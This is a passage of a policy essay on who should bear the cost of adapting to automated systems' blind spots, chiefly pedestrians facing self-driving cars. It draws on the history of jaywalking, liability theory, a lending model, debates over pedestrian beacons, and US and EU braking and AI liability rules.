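American pedestrians have been through something like this. Early in the twentieth century, people walked wherever they liked in city streets, and children played in them. When cars began killing large numbers of people, the public mostly blamed drivers. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 mph.

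The historian Peter Norton describes what happened next in *Street Rivals* (2007) and *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs organized against such limits, and the Cincinnati proposal failed. The same groups also campaigned to make pedestrians responsible for their own safety. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so calling someone a jaywalker mocked them for not knowing how to behave in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. An industry group offered newspapers free accident reports, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Los Angeles adopted strict rules for pedestrians in 1925, which influenced a national model ordinance three years later.

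In Norton's account, the habit of keeping out of the way became a duty because an organized industry with a lot to lose pushed for it. So the history shows that responsibility can move to the people in danger, but not that it does whenever they start being careful.

Automated-car software has already turned the old duty to cross at crosswalks into an assumption that people do. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 ran software that made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. The official investigation mainly blamed the safety driver, who was not watching the road, and criticized Uber's safety procedures, but it also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor.

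In other respects, the comparison with automated cars fails. The jaywalking rule was easy to learn and was the same for every car. No single outfit makes a pedestrian visible to all braking software, so nobody can state a clothing rule, and it is hard to blame pedestrians for breaking one. Manufacturers can also update the software in thousands of cars. There was no equivalent way to change how people drove in 1925, although cars could have been fitted with speed limiters. Motoring clubs helped shift responsibility onto pedestrians in the 1920s, but AAA and ADAC now want manufacturers to fix the software.

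If Millard-Ball is right, cars that reliably stop could even give pedestrians back some of the street. The law can change again too, although in California that took about a century. Since 2023, police there have been able to stop people for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision.

### Institutions and imitators

A duty can also develop without a campaign, as organizations arrange their work around a system. In an example from Trivedi and colleagues, universities rewrote their honor codes and made students submit their work to plagiarism detection services. Some car insurers set premiums by monitoring how people drive, which gives drivers a reason to brake and accelerate differently. Trivedi and colleagues argue that institutions usually adapt more slowly than individuals but with longer-lasting effects, and that habits and infrastructure can make a bad arrangement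 hard to leave.

This could plausibly happen with the telephone company. Once it has dismissed its human operators and published tips on speaking clearly, a caller who doesn't follow them looks uncooperative. But the paper's examples also include online platforms that have repeatedly revised their rules as AI-generated content changed. These examples show that institutions respond to AI systems, but not that their responses become permanent.

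Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, modeled how lenders and loan applicants can get stuck in one arrangement. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Good applicants, who would repay a loan, either apply as they are or pay to look better. Bad applicants either fake their information or pay more to improve. People in each group copy what works, so strategies that do better than the group's average become more common.

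In the basic version, moderate lenders can't detect fakes and strict lenders accept only good applicants who have paid to look better. A lender gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. With equal numbers of good and bad applicants, every starting point tested ended with all lenders being strict, all good applicants paying to adapt, and all bad applicants faking.

No applicant or lender can do better by changing alone. A good applicant who stops adapting gets no loan, and a lender who relaxes its standards approves fakers and loses money. If all lenders relaxed their standards together, good applicants would be better off, but the lenders would not.

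The model has ways out:

- If more than 83% of applicants are good, a second stable result appears, in which lenders are moderate and good applicants don't adapt. With 85% good applicants, 15% of starting points lead there.
- If moderate lenders can detect fakes, 96% of starting points lead to moderate lenders, good applicants who don't adapt, and bad applicants who improve.
- If strict lenders explain their refusals and accept bad applicants who then improve, some starting points lead to cycles in which lenders alternate between relaxing and tightening. Most still leave every good applicant paying to adapt.

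Faster retraining can help good applicants. In a version with 85% good applicants and a larger gain from good loans, lenders ended up moderate from 30% of starting points, and from 52% when they adjusted five times as fast. The faster lenders also ended up accepting the fakers, so a lender would not choose this.

These results come from a simple model with only a few strategies, and nobody has tested them on real lenders. They depend on fakers, whom a lender with relaxed standards would approve. Pedestrian detection has no equivalent to these fakers, so a manufacturer can improve its software without waiting for other manufacturers or pedestrians to change first.

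### When a blind spot lasts

| Mechanism | It entrenches a blind spot when | The blind spot can correct itself when |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data | People can leave, the model serves one group at another's expense, and the developer learns only from those who remain or whom the system selects | Some of the group keep turning up unadapted, the model can serve everyone, and the developer samples people it would otherwise miss |
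| Lost incentive | Most people can adapt, they bear the cost, and they can't go elsewhere | Tests use unadapted behavior, a rival gains by doing better, or the remaining failures are expensive for the company |
| Custom | One known behavior works everywhere, an organized group benefits from requiring it, or relaxing would let in people who fake | Systems respond to different things, fakes are easy to detect, or the law keeps the duty on whoever runs the system |

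The failures are most likely to become permanent in hiring, because employers seldom learn which rejections were wrong, and relaxing their standards would let in more unqualified people. Employers could get the missing evidence at a modest cost by trying some applicants they would otherwise reject, but they have to choose to do it.

The blind spot for reflective clothing should be easier to correct, because manufacturers can collect any missing data by filming as many people in workwear as they like, and a rating body can add reflective clothing to its tests.

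## Who should bear the cost of adapting?

In 2018, a few months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng said that pedestrians should help make automated cars safe. A reporter from The Verge had asked him whether the cars could handle a person on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could handle one at a crosswalk, but he didn't think engineers should prepare for pogo sticks on highways. He wanted the industry to work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate", because safety "isn't just about the quality of the AI technology".

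The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that this would make every bystander responsible for accommodating an imperfect product. The cars had been promoted as a way to end traffic deaths, he argued, but now they would do so only if everyone else changed their behavior. If governments could change how everyone behaves, he wrote, they could do it today and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year. He added that the people who would have to change were not the company's customers.

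The psychologist Gary Marcus also criticized Ng, telling the Los Angeles Times (2018) that he was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". Marcus said trains already give us a vehicle that is safe only when nobody walks near it. Streetsblog's *If Self-Driving Cars Can't Detect Jaywalkers, They Shouldn't Be on the Roads* (2018) pointed out that every intersection is legally a crosswalk, with or without painted stripes. A pedestrian can therefore cross legally where there are no markings to help software recognize someone crossing.

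Ng had a stake in Drive.ai, an automated-car company that was launching a service in Frisco, Texas. His wife had co-founded the company, and he ran a fund that invested in it. But in *Self-driving cars are here*, he asked more of the company than of the people of Frisco. Drive.ai would keep its cars within a limited area, paint them bright orange so that people recognized them, put panels on the outside to communicate with pedestrians, and teach residents how the cars behave. He asked residents to obey the law and be considerate of the cars.

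### The case for asking pedestrians to help

People have always changed their behavior for new vehicles. In Ng's examples, people learned not to stand in front of trains, and drivers learned to approach school buses slowly because a child may run out.

Some of this care would make sense even if the software were perfect. A car traveling at 30 mph needs about 13 meters to stop on a dry road after the brakes engage, so it will hit a child who runs out from behind a van five meters ahead. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, Brad Templeton, who has worked with Google and the delivery robot company Starship, says he thinks pedestrians should be smart enough not to dart out from places where cars can't see them. That takes a few seconds and works with every car, unlike a choice of clothes.

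Delaying driverless cars may also lead to more deaths. Waymo's *Advocacy Meets Innovation* reports that over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. If cars this safe could replace human drivers soon, holding them back until they can handle every unusual case, such as someone on a pogo stick, would do more harm than good.

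The journalist David Zipper argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) that the safety benefit has not been shown, and that cities have many better ways to prevent deaths anyway. He also warns that driverless taxis may lead people to travel more by car. If injuries per mile halved but miles doubled, the number of injuries would stay the same.

Even if automated cars are safer overall, a blind spot in their software can leave some people worse off. In a hypothetical region, human drivers kill 100 pedestrians a year, including five wheelchair users. Automated cars would kill 20, including ten wheelchair users. Waiting three years for software that handles wheelchairs would result in 240 more deaths overall but 15 fewer among wheelchair users.

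Templeton holds that automated cars have an absolute duty not to put pedestrians at more risk than human drivers do. The cars in this example meet that duty toward pedestrians as a whole and violate it toward wheelchair users, who can't escape the extra danger by being considerate. (A real company would have more than two options. It could start now and drive more slowly, or stay off the streets where its cars do badly.)

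### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. This suggests that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost.

Under the traditional test for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the court instead ask which side was in the better position to make that comparison and act on it. Their test usually puts the cost of adapting on the side responsible for the camera, even though a white sweatshirt for the pedestrian costs less than a better camera.

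A pedestrian can't tell which clothes would be safest, because the best outfit in the IIHS tests depended on the car and the street lighting. The manufacturer can test its detector on pictures of people in all kinds of clothing, estimate what an improvement would cost, and install it in thousands of cars. Running out from behind a van is different, because the pedestrian knows about the van and the danger, and the manufacturer can do little about either.

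In hiring, each side knows something the other doesn't. The employer knows what its software looks for, and the applicant knows whether she can program. It would take the least effort overall if the employer stated which skills it wants listed and applicants listed the ones they have, which might take them a minute. But the employer also wants to avoid bad hires, so it has reason to name the skills without publishing exactly how it scores them.

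### Care on both sides

Economists usually treat an accident as something that both sides can make less likely. In the standard model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys along with the rest of the field, the injurer spends *x* on care and the victim spends *y*. The chance of an accident, *p*, falls as either of them spends more. The goal is to minimize

*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

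where *L* is the loss if an accident happens. Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars a year.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Car company only | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Pedestrians only | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The total is lowest when both take care, which supports Ng's claim that the car's behavior isn't the only thing that matters. But even then, $5 million of harm remains, and the table doesn't show who should pay for it.

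Two legal rules would lead to the same amount of care but divide the costs differently. Under a negligence rule, the company pays for the harm only if it was careless, so it spends $4 million on care and pedestrians bear $6 million, which is their own care plus all the remaining harm. Under strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence, the company pays for the harm unless the pedestrian was careless, so it bears $9 million and pedestrians bear $1 million. Neither side can save money under either rule by being careless.

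The model assumes that people know which precautions work. If pedestrians spend their million on reflective strips but the approaching cars can't classify people who wear them, the money buys no protection from the software.

Timing matters too, because a manufacturer designs its software long before a pedestrian meets the car. Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, studied accidents in which one side acts first and the other responds. He found that liability rules lead to the right amount of care if they make the second side act properly when, and only when, the first side has.

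That condition is hard to meet with pedestrians. Someone who suspects that a car won't detect them will keep out of its way whatever a court might award, because no payment makes up for being killed. The manufacturer can rely on this caution and leave the blind spot unfixed.

The model fits hiring less well because it assumes that effort by either side reduces harm. In hiring, effort by unqualified applicants makes the results worse. Effort by qualified applicants can also cancel out, as when every applicant has a language model rewrite their résumé. Asking everyone to take more care then adds work without reducing errors.

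### Who creates the risk, and who profits

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, George Fletcher (1972) rejected the idea that accident law should mainly minimize costs. He compared the risks that the two sides impose on each other. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither has a special claim on the other. But when one side imposes a much greater risk than it faces in return, he argued, anyone injured as a result on the other side is entitled to compensation, even if stopping the activity would cost society more than it saved.

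A pedestrian poses almost no danger to someone inside a car, so on Fletcher's account the side that puts the car on the road should pay. His argument doesn't depend on profit, which is a separate reason for the same conclusion. The company and its passengers benefit from the trip and can share the cost through fares, while the people the car passes get little from it.

People who care only about costs can reach the same conclusion. The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents?* proposes making manufacturers pay for car accidents, including those involving ordinary cars, because they are in the best position to reduce the costs and insure against them. Approaches based on cost and fairness give different answers when the pedestrian can avoid the accident at a lower cost than the manufacturer. Geistfeld (2003) notes in *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort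 Law* that people disagree sharply about whether the law should aim only for the lowest costs and ignore fairness.

Fletcher's principle is harder to apply to selection because each side puts the other at risk. A lender may wrongly refuse an applicant, and an applicant may not repay the loan. The extra burden on honest applicants comes largely from dishonest ones, who would be the obvious people to bear it. But nobody can identify them, so the lender and the honest applicants have to share it.

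An employer that requires a $40 test could refund the fee to everyone who passes. Qualified applicants would then end up paying nothing, while people who expect to fail would still have a reason not to apply. This works only if the test is hard to fake, and it doesn't help someone who can't spare $40 for a month or can't take the test in the form offered.

### Fitting the system to the person

According to the social model of disability, a disabled person's surroundings cause many of the difficulties that people usually blame on the person's body. The model comes from British campaigners, above all the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, which argued in the 1970s that society disables people with impairments. On this view, if a wheelchair user can't get into a building because of its stairs, the stairs are the problem.

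On this view, Jutta Treviranus's friend, who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet, is moving in the way that works for her, and software that would drive into her is defective. This holds no matter how rare her way of moving is or how much the repair costs per person, whereas the cost-based approaches would take both into account.

The principle can't make the manufacturer responsible for everything. No design lets a car stop instantly, so pedestrians will always have to adjust to cars that move at any real speed. A city could reduce how much they have to adjust by lowering the speed limit, which would also help people who find it hard to cross quickly.

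In selection, who should adapt depends on whether the thing a person would have to change matters to the decision. An employer that needs a programmer can refuse someone who can't program, but it has no similar reason to refuse an applicant whose answers its software can't transcribe because he stutters. This test gives a better answer in his case than the principle of the cheapest avoider, which might require him to find another way to apply if that cost less than fixing the software.

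Templeton reaches a similar rule for practical reasons in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. His "first law of robocars" is that developers should improve the car to match the world they are given. A car that needs better road markings or better-behaved pedestrians works only where those already exist, and its developer has to wait for other people to provide them.

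Ng had earlier proposed some changes of that kind with his colleague Yuanqing Lin. According to Highways Magazine's summary of their *Wired* article, they considered "modest changes" to infrastructure essential because making cars drive like humans was not feasible. They suggested, among other things, that road crews log their work before starting and that police officers get a more reliable way to direct automated cars. These changes would require little of pedestrians, but public authorities would do much of the work for a private product. Some public bodies already carry burdens of this sort. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports on a CNN investigation that found driverless taxis disrupting emergency responses.

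### Beacons for pedestrians and cyclists

A beacon is a small transmitter that sends its carrier's location to nearby cars. It could help a car detect someone behind a parked van, which better cameras on the car cannot do. It also moves part of the job of detection from the car to the person carrying the beacon.

Anthony Rowe, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, built an early prototype, a bicycle loaded with instruments that predict how it will move and could warn a car. He admitted he wouldn't be happy riding it every day but hoped a phone could eventually do the same job. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Cars Should Accommodate People, Not the Other Way Around* accepted such equipment for testing but objected to requiring it on public streets. The article cited a detection algorithm that spotted only 74% of cyclists. That figure is old, but it explains why engineers at the time wanted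 equipment on the bicycle.

According to ETA's *'Beaconisation' will heap further blame on cyclists and pedestrians* (2021), the $1.2 trillion infrastructure bill that the US House of Representatives passed in November 2021 endorsed the idea of cyclists and pedestrians carrying beacons. ETA, a British company that sells cycle insurance, feared that courts would blame people who didn't carry one. It cited the case of Bethany Probert, a child hit by a speeding driver as she walked along a grass verge. A judge awarded £5 million for her care, but the driver's insurer argued that she was partly responsible because she had not worn high-visibility clothing, and her family accepted less.

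In a recent trial, drivers use the new equipment. The City of Bellevue's *Want to test a crosswalk safety app?* (2026) invited drivers in the Seattle suburb to test a phone app throughout October that alerts them when pedestrians are entering crosswalks. Such alerts can come from sensors at the crosswalk or from pedestrians' phones. With sensors, pedestrians would need no equipment, but the system would work only at crosswalks where the city had installed sensors.

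Whether beacons are the cheaper precaution depends on the numbers of people and cars. Suppose a city has a million people and a beacon costs $15 a year. The alternative is to upgrade each automated car once so that it detects people equally well without beacons, and the cars last eight years. (These figures are invented, and they ignore the cost of fitting cars with receivers.)

| Precaution | Cost at the start | Cost each year | Total over eight years |
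|---|---|---|---|
| Beacons for a million people | – | $15 million | $120 million |
| Upgrade for 20,000 cars at $300 each | $6 million | – | $6 million |
| Upgrade for 20,000 cars at $3,000 each | $60 million | – | $60 million |
| Upgrade for 200,000 cars at $3,000 each | $600 million | – | $600 million |

The upgrade costs less than five months of beacons at $300 a car and the same as four years of beacons at $3,000, which is still a saving over the life of the cars. With ten times as many cars, beacons become far cheaper per car, because the city needs no more of them than before. The cost argument for beacons therefore gets stronger as automated cars become common.

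The fact that beacons are the cheapest precaution doesn't settle who should buy them. The company running the 200,000 cars could give everyone a free beacon, at a cost to the company of $75 per car per year.

Making the company pay also improves the choice between upgrading cars and giving pedestrians beacons. Upgrading 20,000 cars at $3,000 each costs $60 million, while the beacons cost $120 million. If pedestrians have to buy the beacons, the company saves money by leaving its cars alone, and the public spends twice what the upgrade would have cost. If the company has to pay for whichever precaution it relies on, it will upgrade the cars. Pedestrians can't solve this by bargaining, since a million people can't each negotiate with a fleet operator.

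A pedestrian who carries a beacon is easier for a car to detect, which lowers the manufacturer's costs but complicates liability law. According to *A Neglected Interdependency in Liability Theory*, most of the usual liability rules stop giving both sides the right incentives when the victim's precaution changes the injurer's cost of taking care. A pedestrian deciding whether to spend $15 on a beacon has no reason to consider how much the manufacturer would save.

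Free beacons would still create problems. A beacon reveals its carrier's location, and someone with enough receivers could track that person across the city unless the beacon's identifier kept changing. People hiding from a violent former partner may reasonably refuse to carry one. Others will forget theirs or let the battery run out. The European Cyclists' Federation asked, "Should we also equip children walking to school?" It prefers lower speeds, fewer cars and separate bicycle lanes, which protect people whether or not they carry a beacon.

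Beacons could increase the danger to people without them. Suppose a car's cameras pick up an unclear shape that is equally likely to be a person or an object, and 90% of people carry beacons. If the shape sends no signal, the chance that it is a person falls from 50% to about 9%, because most people would have sent one. Software that uses this information correctly will be less likely to brake for the remaining 10%, who include many children, visitors and people with dead phones. A developer can prevent this by letting a signal raise the estimate but not letting the lack of one lower it. The cars would then still need to detect people without beacons reliably, so the manufacturer could not save much on cameras and software.

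### What Waymo said about cycle lanes

A remark attributed to Waymo seemed to show the company openly expecting other road users to adapt. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reported in April that Waymo had told advocates it was "too high a bar" to expect its cars to respect bicycle lanes, because customers expect to be dropped off in them. This account came from Christopher White, who directs the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition, and the article cited no document or named Waymo employee to support it.

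Waymo denied it. A spokesperson told the British cycling site road.cc that its cars "take the safest action available" at pick-ups and drop-offs and often circle the block to find a suitable place. In November, road.cc nevertheless attributed the phrase to Waymo in the headline of *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve* (2026). The phrase is better treated as a disputed, second-hand claim.

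There is better evidence that the cars stop in bicycle lanes. According to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Turn San Francisco Bike Lanes Into Drop-Off Zones* (2026), a partly AI-generated local news report, a safety researcher photographed one stopped in a bicycle lane near the Ferry Building. According to the same report, Waymo told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that pick-up and drop-off was "a complex challenge" and that it supported more loading zones and better protection for bicycle lanes. A cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, is also suing the company over serious injuries. She says that one of its taxis stopped in her lane and that a passenger opened a door into her, knocking her into another Waymo car.

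When a cyclist has to swerve around a stopped taxi, the company's choice of where to stop has shifted a burden onto someone who isn't its customer. The case is relevant for that reason, although she isn't adapting in the sense used here, since the car may have detected her well enough. If the taxi stopped around the corner, the passenger would walk for a minute. If it stops in the lane, the cyclists who arrive during that minute have to ride into traffic. The passenger gets the benefit, and the company can compare the two burdens far more easily than the cyclists can.

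In Streetsblog's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), a Waymo policy manager also asked cities to set permit standards for cars waiting at the curb between trips, arguing that policy rather than physics limits the space there. Clear places to stop would probably help cyclists too. But curb space is public, so a city that provides it to a taxi fleet without charging for permits is paying part of the fleet's costs.

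### Where the sides really differ

Nobody in the 2018 dispute thought pedestrians should stop looking where they are going. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, Brooks wrote that on a dark country road he would climb into the bushes if necessary to let a car pass, because he couldn't tell whether its driver had seen him. He and Ng also expected early automated cars to stay within limited areas.

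They disagreed about precautions that people need to take only because the software is weak. "Lawful and considerate" could mean not running into traffic, which every driver may reasonably expect, or it could mean crossing only at painted lines because the software does better there. One test is whether the precaution would make sense around an attentive human driver. If it wouldn't, the pedestrian is making up for a defect in the product, and the company should fix the defect or pay for the precaution.

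They also disagreed about how quickly the technology would improve. In 2018, Ng wrote that no company had a realistic plan for reliably interpreting a construction worker's hand gestures, and wanted workers to have another way to communicate with the fleet. Uber and Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that they were aiming for cars that could handle the world as it is. Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities, so Ng was probably too pessimistic about what companies could do without retraining the public. But he had identified a difficult problem. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued a recall in November 2026, partly because its cars had trouble at intersections where a person was directing traffic. Waymo's remedy was to update the cars' software, which didn't require the police to change their signals.

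Even if everyone accepted the same forecasts, people would still disagree about values. Someone who counts only total deaths would accept the automated cars in the wheelchair example and try to improve them later, but someone who thinks each group has a right not to be put in greater danger would reject them. Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe* goes further and calls for "no mistakes, from day one". No human driver could meet that standard, and applying it literally would keep out cars that would save many cyclists. It also demands, more reasonably, that companies show their cars can mix safely with everyone in a particular place before using them there.

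People also disagree about how much consent matters. In the economic models, only the costs and the chance of an accident count, so it makes no difference that the pedestrian never chose the car. Brooks thought it mattered a great deal that the people taking the risk were not the customers. Consent matters less in hiring and lending, where applicants choose to apply and expect to prove something about themselves, but they can still object to proving it in a form that suits only the software.

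## Whom do current laws and safety tests require to adapt?

Most of the laws and tests that cover these systems put duties on manufacturers, deployers or employers. The American rules that require road workers to wear high-visibility clothing are unusual because they put a duty on the person in the road. But non-users may still have to adapt if a test leaves out people like them or a law helps only those who ask.

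### The American braking standard

In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). It requires new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking (AEB) that works for pedestrians as well as for other vehicles. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, under *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A car passes the pedestrian tests only if it doesn't touch the dummy.

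| Dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult crossing faster from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

The night tests allow at most 0.2 lux of light besides the car's own, which rules out street lighting, and the car has to pass with low beams and with high beams. These tests are much harder than the IIHS study, in which cars approached at 40 km/h. A car needs more than twice the distance to brake from 60 km/h as from 40, and even at 40, two of the three cars in the study did badly on an unlit road.

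The standard sets strict requirements for an adult in ordinary clothes on a dark road but none specific to a road worker in reflective gear, because no test run uses such gear. The child dummy is used only in daylight. No test includes a wheelchair, and all take place on dry pavement, never in rain or fog. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, the two dummies must have the "appearance and radar cross section" of an adult and a child.

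A manufacturer could pass every test with software that ignores reflective strips, which is how the advice to wear them could eventually become wrong.

NHTSA could add reflective workwear to its tests without specifying new clothing, because the clothing AAA used meets an existing American specification. That specification, ANSI Class 3, calls for a fluorescent shirt and pants with retroreflective material.

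FMVSS 127 also limits needless braking, but it has only two tests for it. At 80 km/h, the car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and it must not brake noticeably harder than the driver does. Neither test includes reflective roadside posts, so a manufacturer that made its software more likely to brake for bright bands would have to check for needless braking itself. If a blocked sensor stops the system from meeting the standard, the car has to warn its driver, but pedestrians ahead get no warning.

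### A deadline that may move to 2031

Manufacturers must comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 1, 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing both dates by two years. The title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading, because the 2029 deadline remains law unless the agency adopts a final rule after a 60-day comment period.

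The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speeds and in low light. AAA found that cars had improved at night, but improved cars can still fail a test that allows no collisions at speeds up to about 40 mph.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary. The group found it odd that the department seeking the delay was also speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking too.

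Automakers would still sell cars with AEB under the proposal. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The delay would affect how well the system has to work, mostly in the conditions that are worst for pedestrians.

NHTSA has already amended the standard once in response to petitions. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the rules for driver warnings and corrected an error in the test with the hidden pedestrian. A court challenge to the whole standard is on hold, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

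### Euro NCAP's night tests

Euro NCAP has included pedestrian tests at night in its car ratings since 2018. A manufacturer may legally sell a car that does badly in them, so the only pressure to do better comes from the rating.

ADAC notes that the required test scenarios don't include reflective clothing. A car therefore loses no points for failing to detect a child in a reflective vest, and parents can't tell from the rating whether a car has this problem.

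### Lamps that show when software is driving

A driverless car could also signal to people that it is driving itself. In October 2026, NHTSA proposed rules for cyan marker lamps that would light up when an automated system is driving and nobody inside is expected to watch the road. Each car would have four to eight steady lamps, placed so that there are some on every side.

A driverless car without the cyan lamps would still be legal, as Potter points out in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not estimated any safety benefit and says it lacks the information to make the lamps compulsory. The comment period ended on November 25, and the rule is still a proposal.

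A pedestrian who saw a lit lamp would know not to bother looking for a driver's eyes, but she still wouldn't know whether the car had detected her, which she needs to know before stepping out. She would learn very little from an unlit car, since it might have a human driver or belong to a company that skipped the lamps. A blind pedestrian would get no information from the lamps. An ordinary car with AEB, whose driver is supposed to be watching, wouldn't have them.

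A signal that marks a car as automated would make the car easier to recognize. Someone who knows that automated cars have trouble with her wheelchair could use the signal to keep back, but she would still be the one adapting.

### When an injured pedestrian is partly at fault

No general American rule requires ordinary pedestrians to dress so that a car's software can detect them. After a crash, though, a court can ask whether the pedestrian took reasonable care, which affects how much money she gets. Most states use some form of *comparative negligence*, which divides fault between the two sides in percentages.

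| Rule | She is 20% at fault | She is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence (California) | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence (Texas) | $800,000 | $0 |
| Contributory negligence (Virginia) | $0 | $0 |

Under comparative negligence, juries usually decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each side, and a defendant can argue that a pedestrian crossed in the wrong place or wore dark clothes. Arizona uses pure comparative negligence, so Elaine Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk could have reduced her family's compensation but not eliminated it. The family settled with Uber, and no court set a figure.

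If most people carried beacons, a court might fault someone for not carrying one, and a duty to adapt could arise without any legislature voting for it.

Under American vehicle safety law, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. A pedestrian in reflective clothing could still argue that software which passed FMVSS 127 was defective, but she would need experts and access to the car's data to prove it.

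In France, by contrast, a 1985 statute called the loi Badinter normally prevents a pedestrian's own carelessness from reducing what the driver's insurer pays for her bodily injuries. The main exception is when her inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident, and even that rarely counts against children under 16 or people over 70.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives a right to compensation to any natural person harmed by a defective product, including a bystander who never bought or used the product. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

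The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it is built into a car or supplied separately. Free, open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer usually has a defense if the defect appeared only after the product went on sale. That defense fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the software was under the manufacturer's control. This exception matters a lot if ADAC is right that new software could fix the problem with reflective clothing.

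Another defense protects manufacturers from liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. IIHS, AAA and ADAC have published tests on reflective clothing, so a carmaker would struggle to use that defense for this blind spot. The defense might still work for a blind spot that nobody has tested.

Courts can order a company to disclose evidence if the injured person's claim is plausible. If she shows that a defect is likely, but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect unless the company proves otherwise. These rules partly make up for a pedestrian's inability to inspect the software that failed to detect her.

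Her own fault can still reduce or eliminate her compensation, as under comparative negligence. The court also asks what safety the public is entitled to expect, and a company might argue that nobody expects emergency braking to work every time.

EU countries had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive, so for years the new rules won't cover most cars that hit pedestrians. If a country misses the deadline, its residents could also have to wait longer for the new protections, because a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company.

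The new rules cover death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. They don't cover purely financial losses or discrimination alone, so if hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant has no claim under them. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What the AI Act gives people who are not users

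The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) comes closer to helping that applicant. It classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls. Developers of these systems must use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system will judge, and check the data for biases. If a system keeps learning while in use, the developer must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. This addresses part of the retraining problem, but it does not address the effort people put into being recognized.

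Under the EU AI Act, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to the authorities.

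She gets an explanation only after she is rejected, and only if she asks. It might show that the software misread her résumé, but the Act doesn't require the employer to read the résumé again.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so applicants may have to wait for it too.

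People subject to AI systems they never chose to use already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. When a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means, they can generally demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It is less clear that they have these rights if a recruiter makes the final decision after looking at the software's score.

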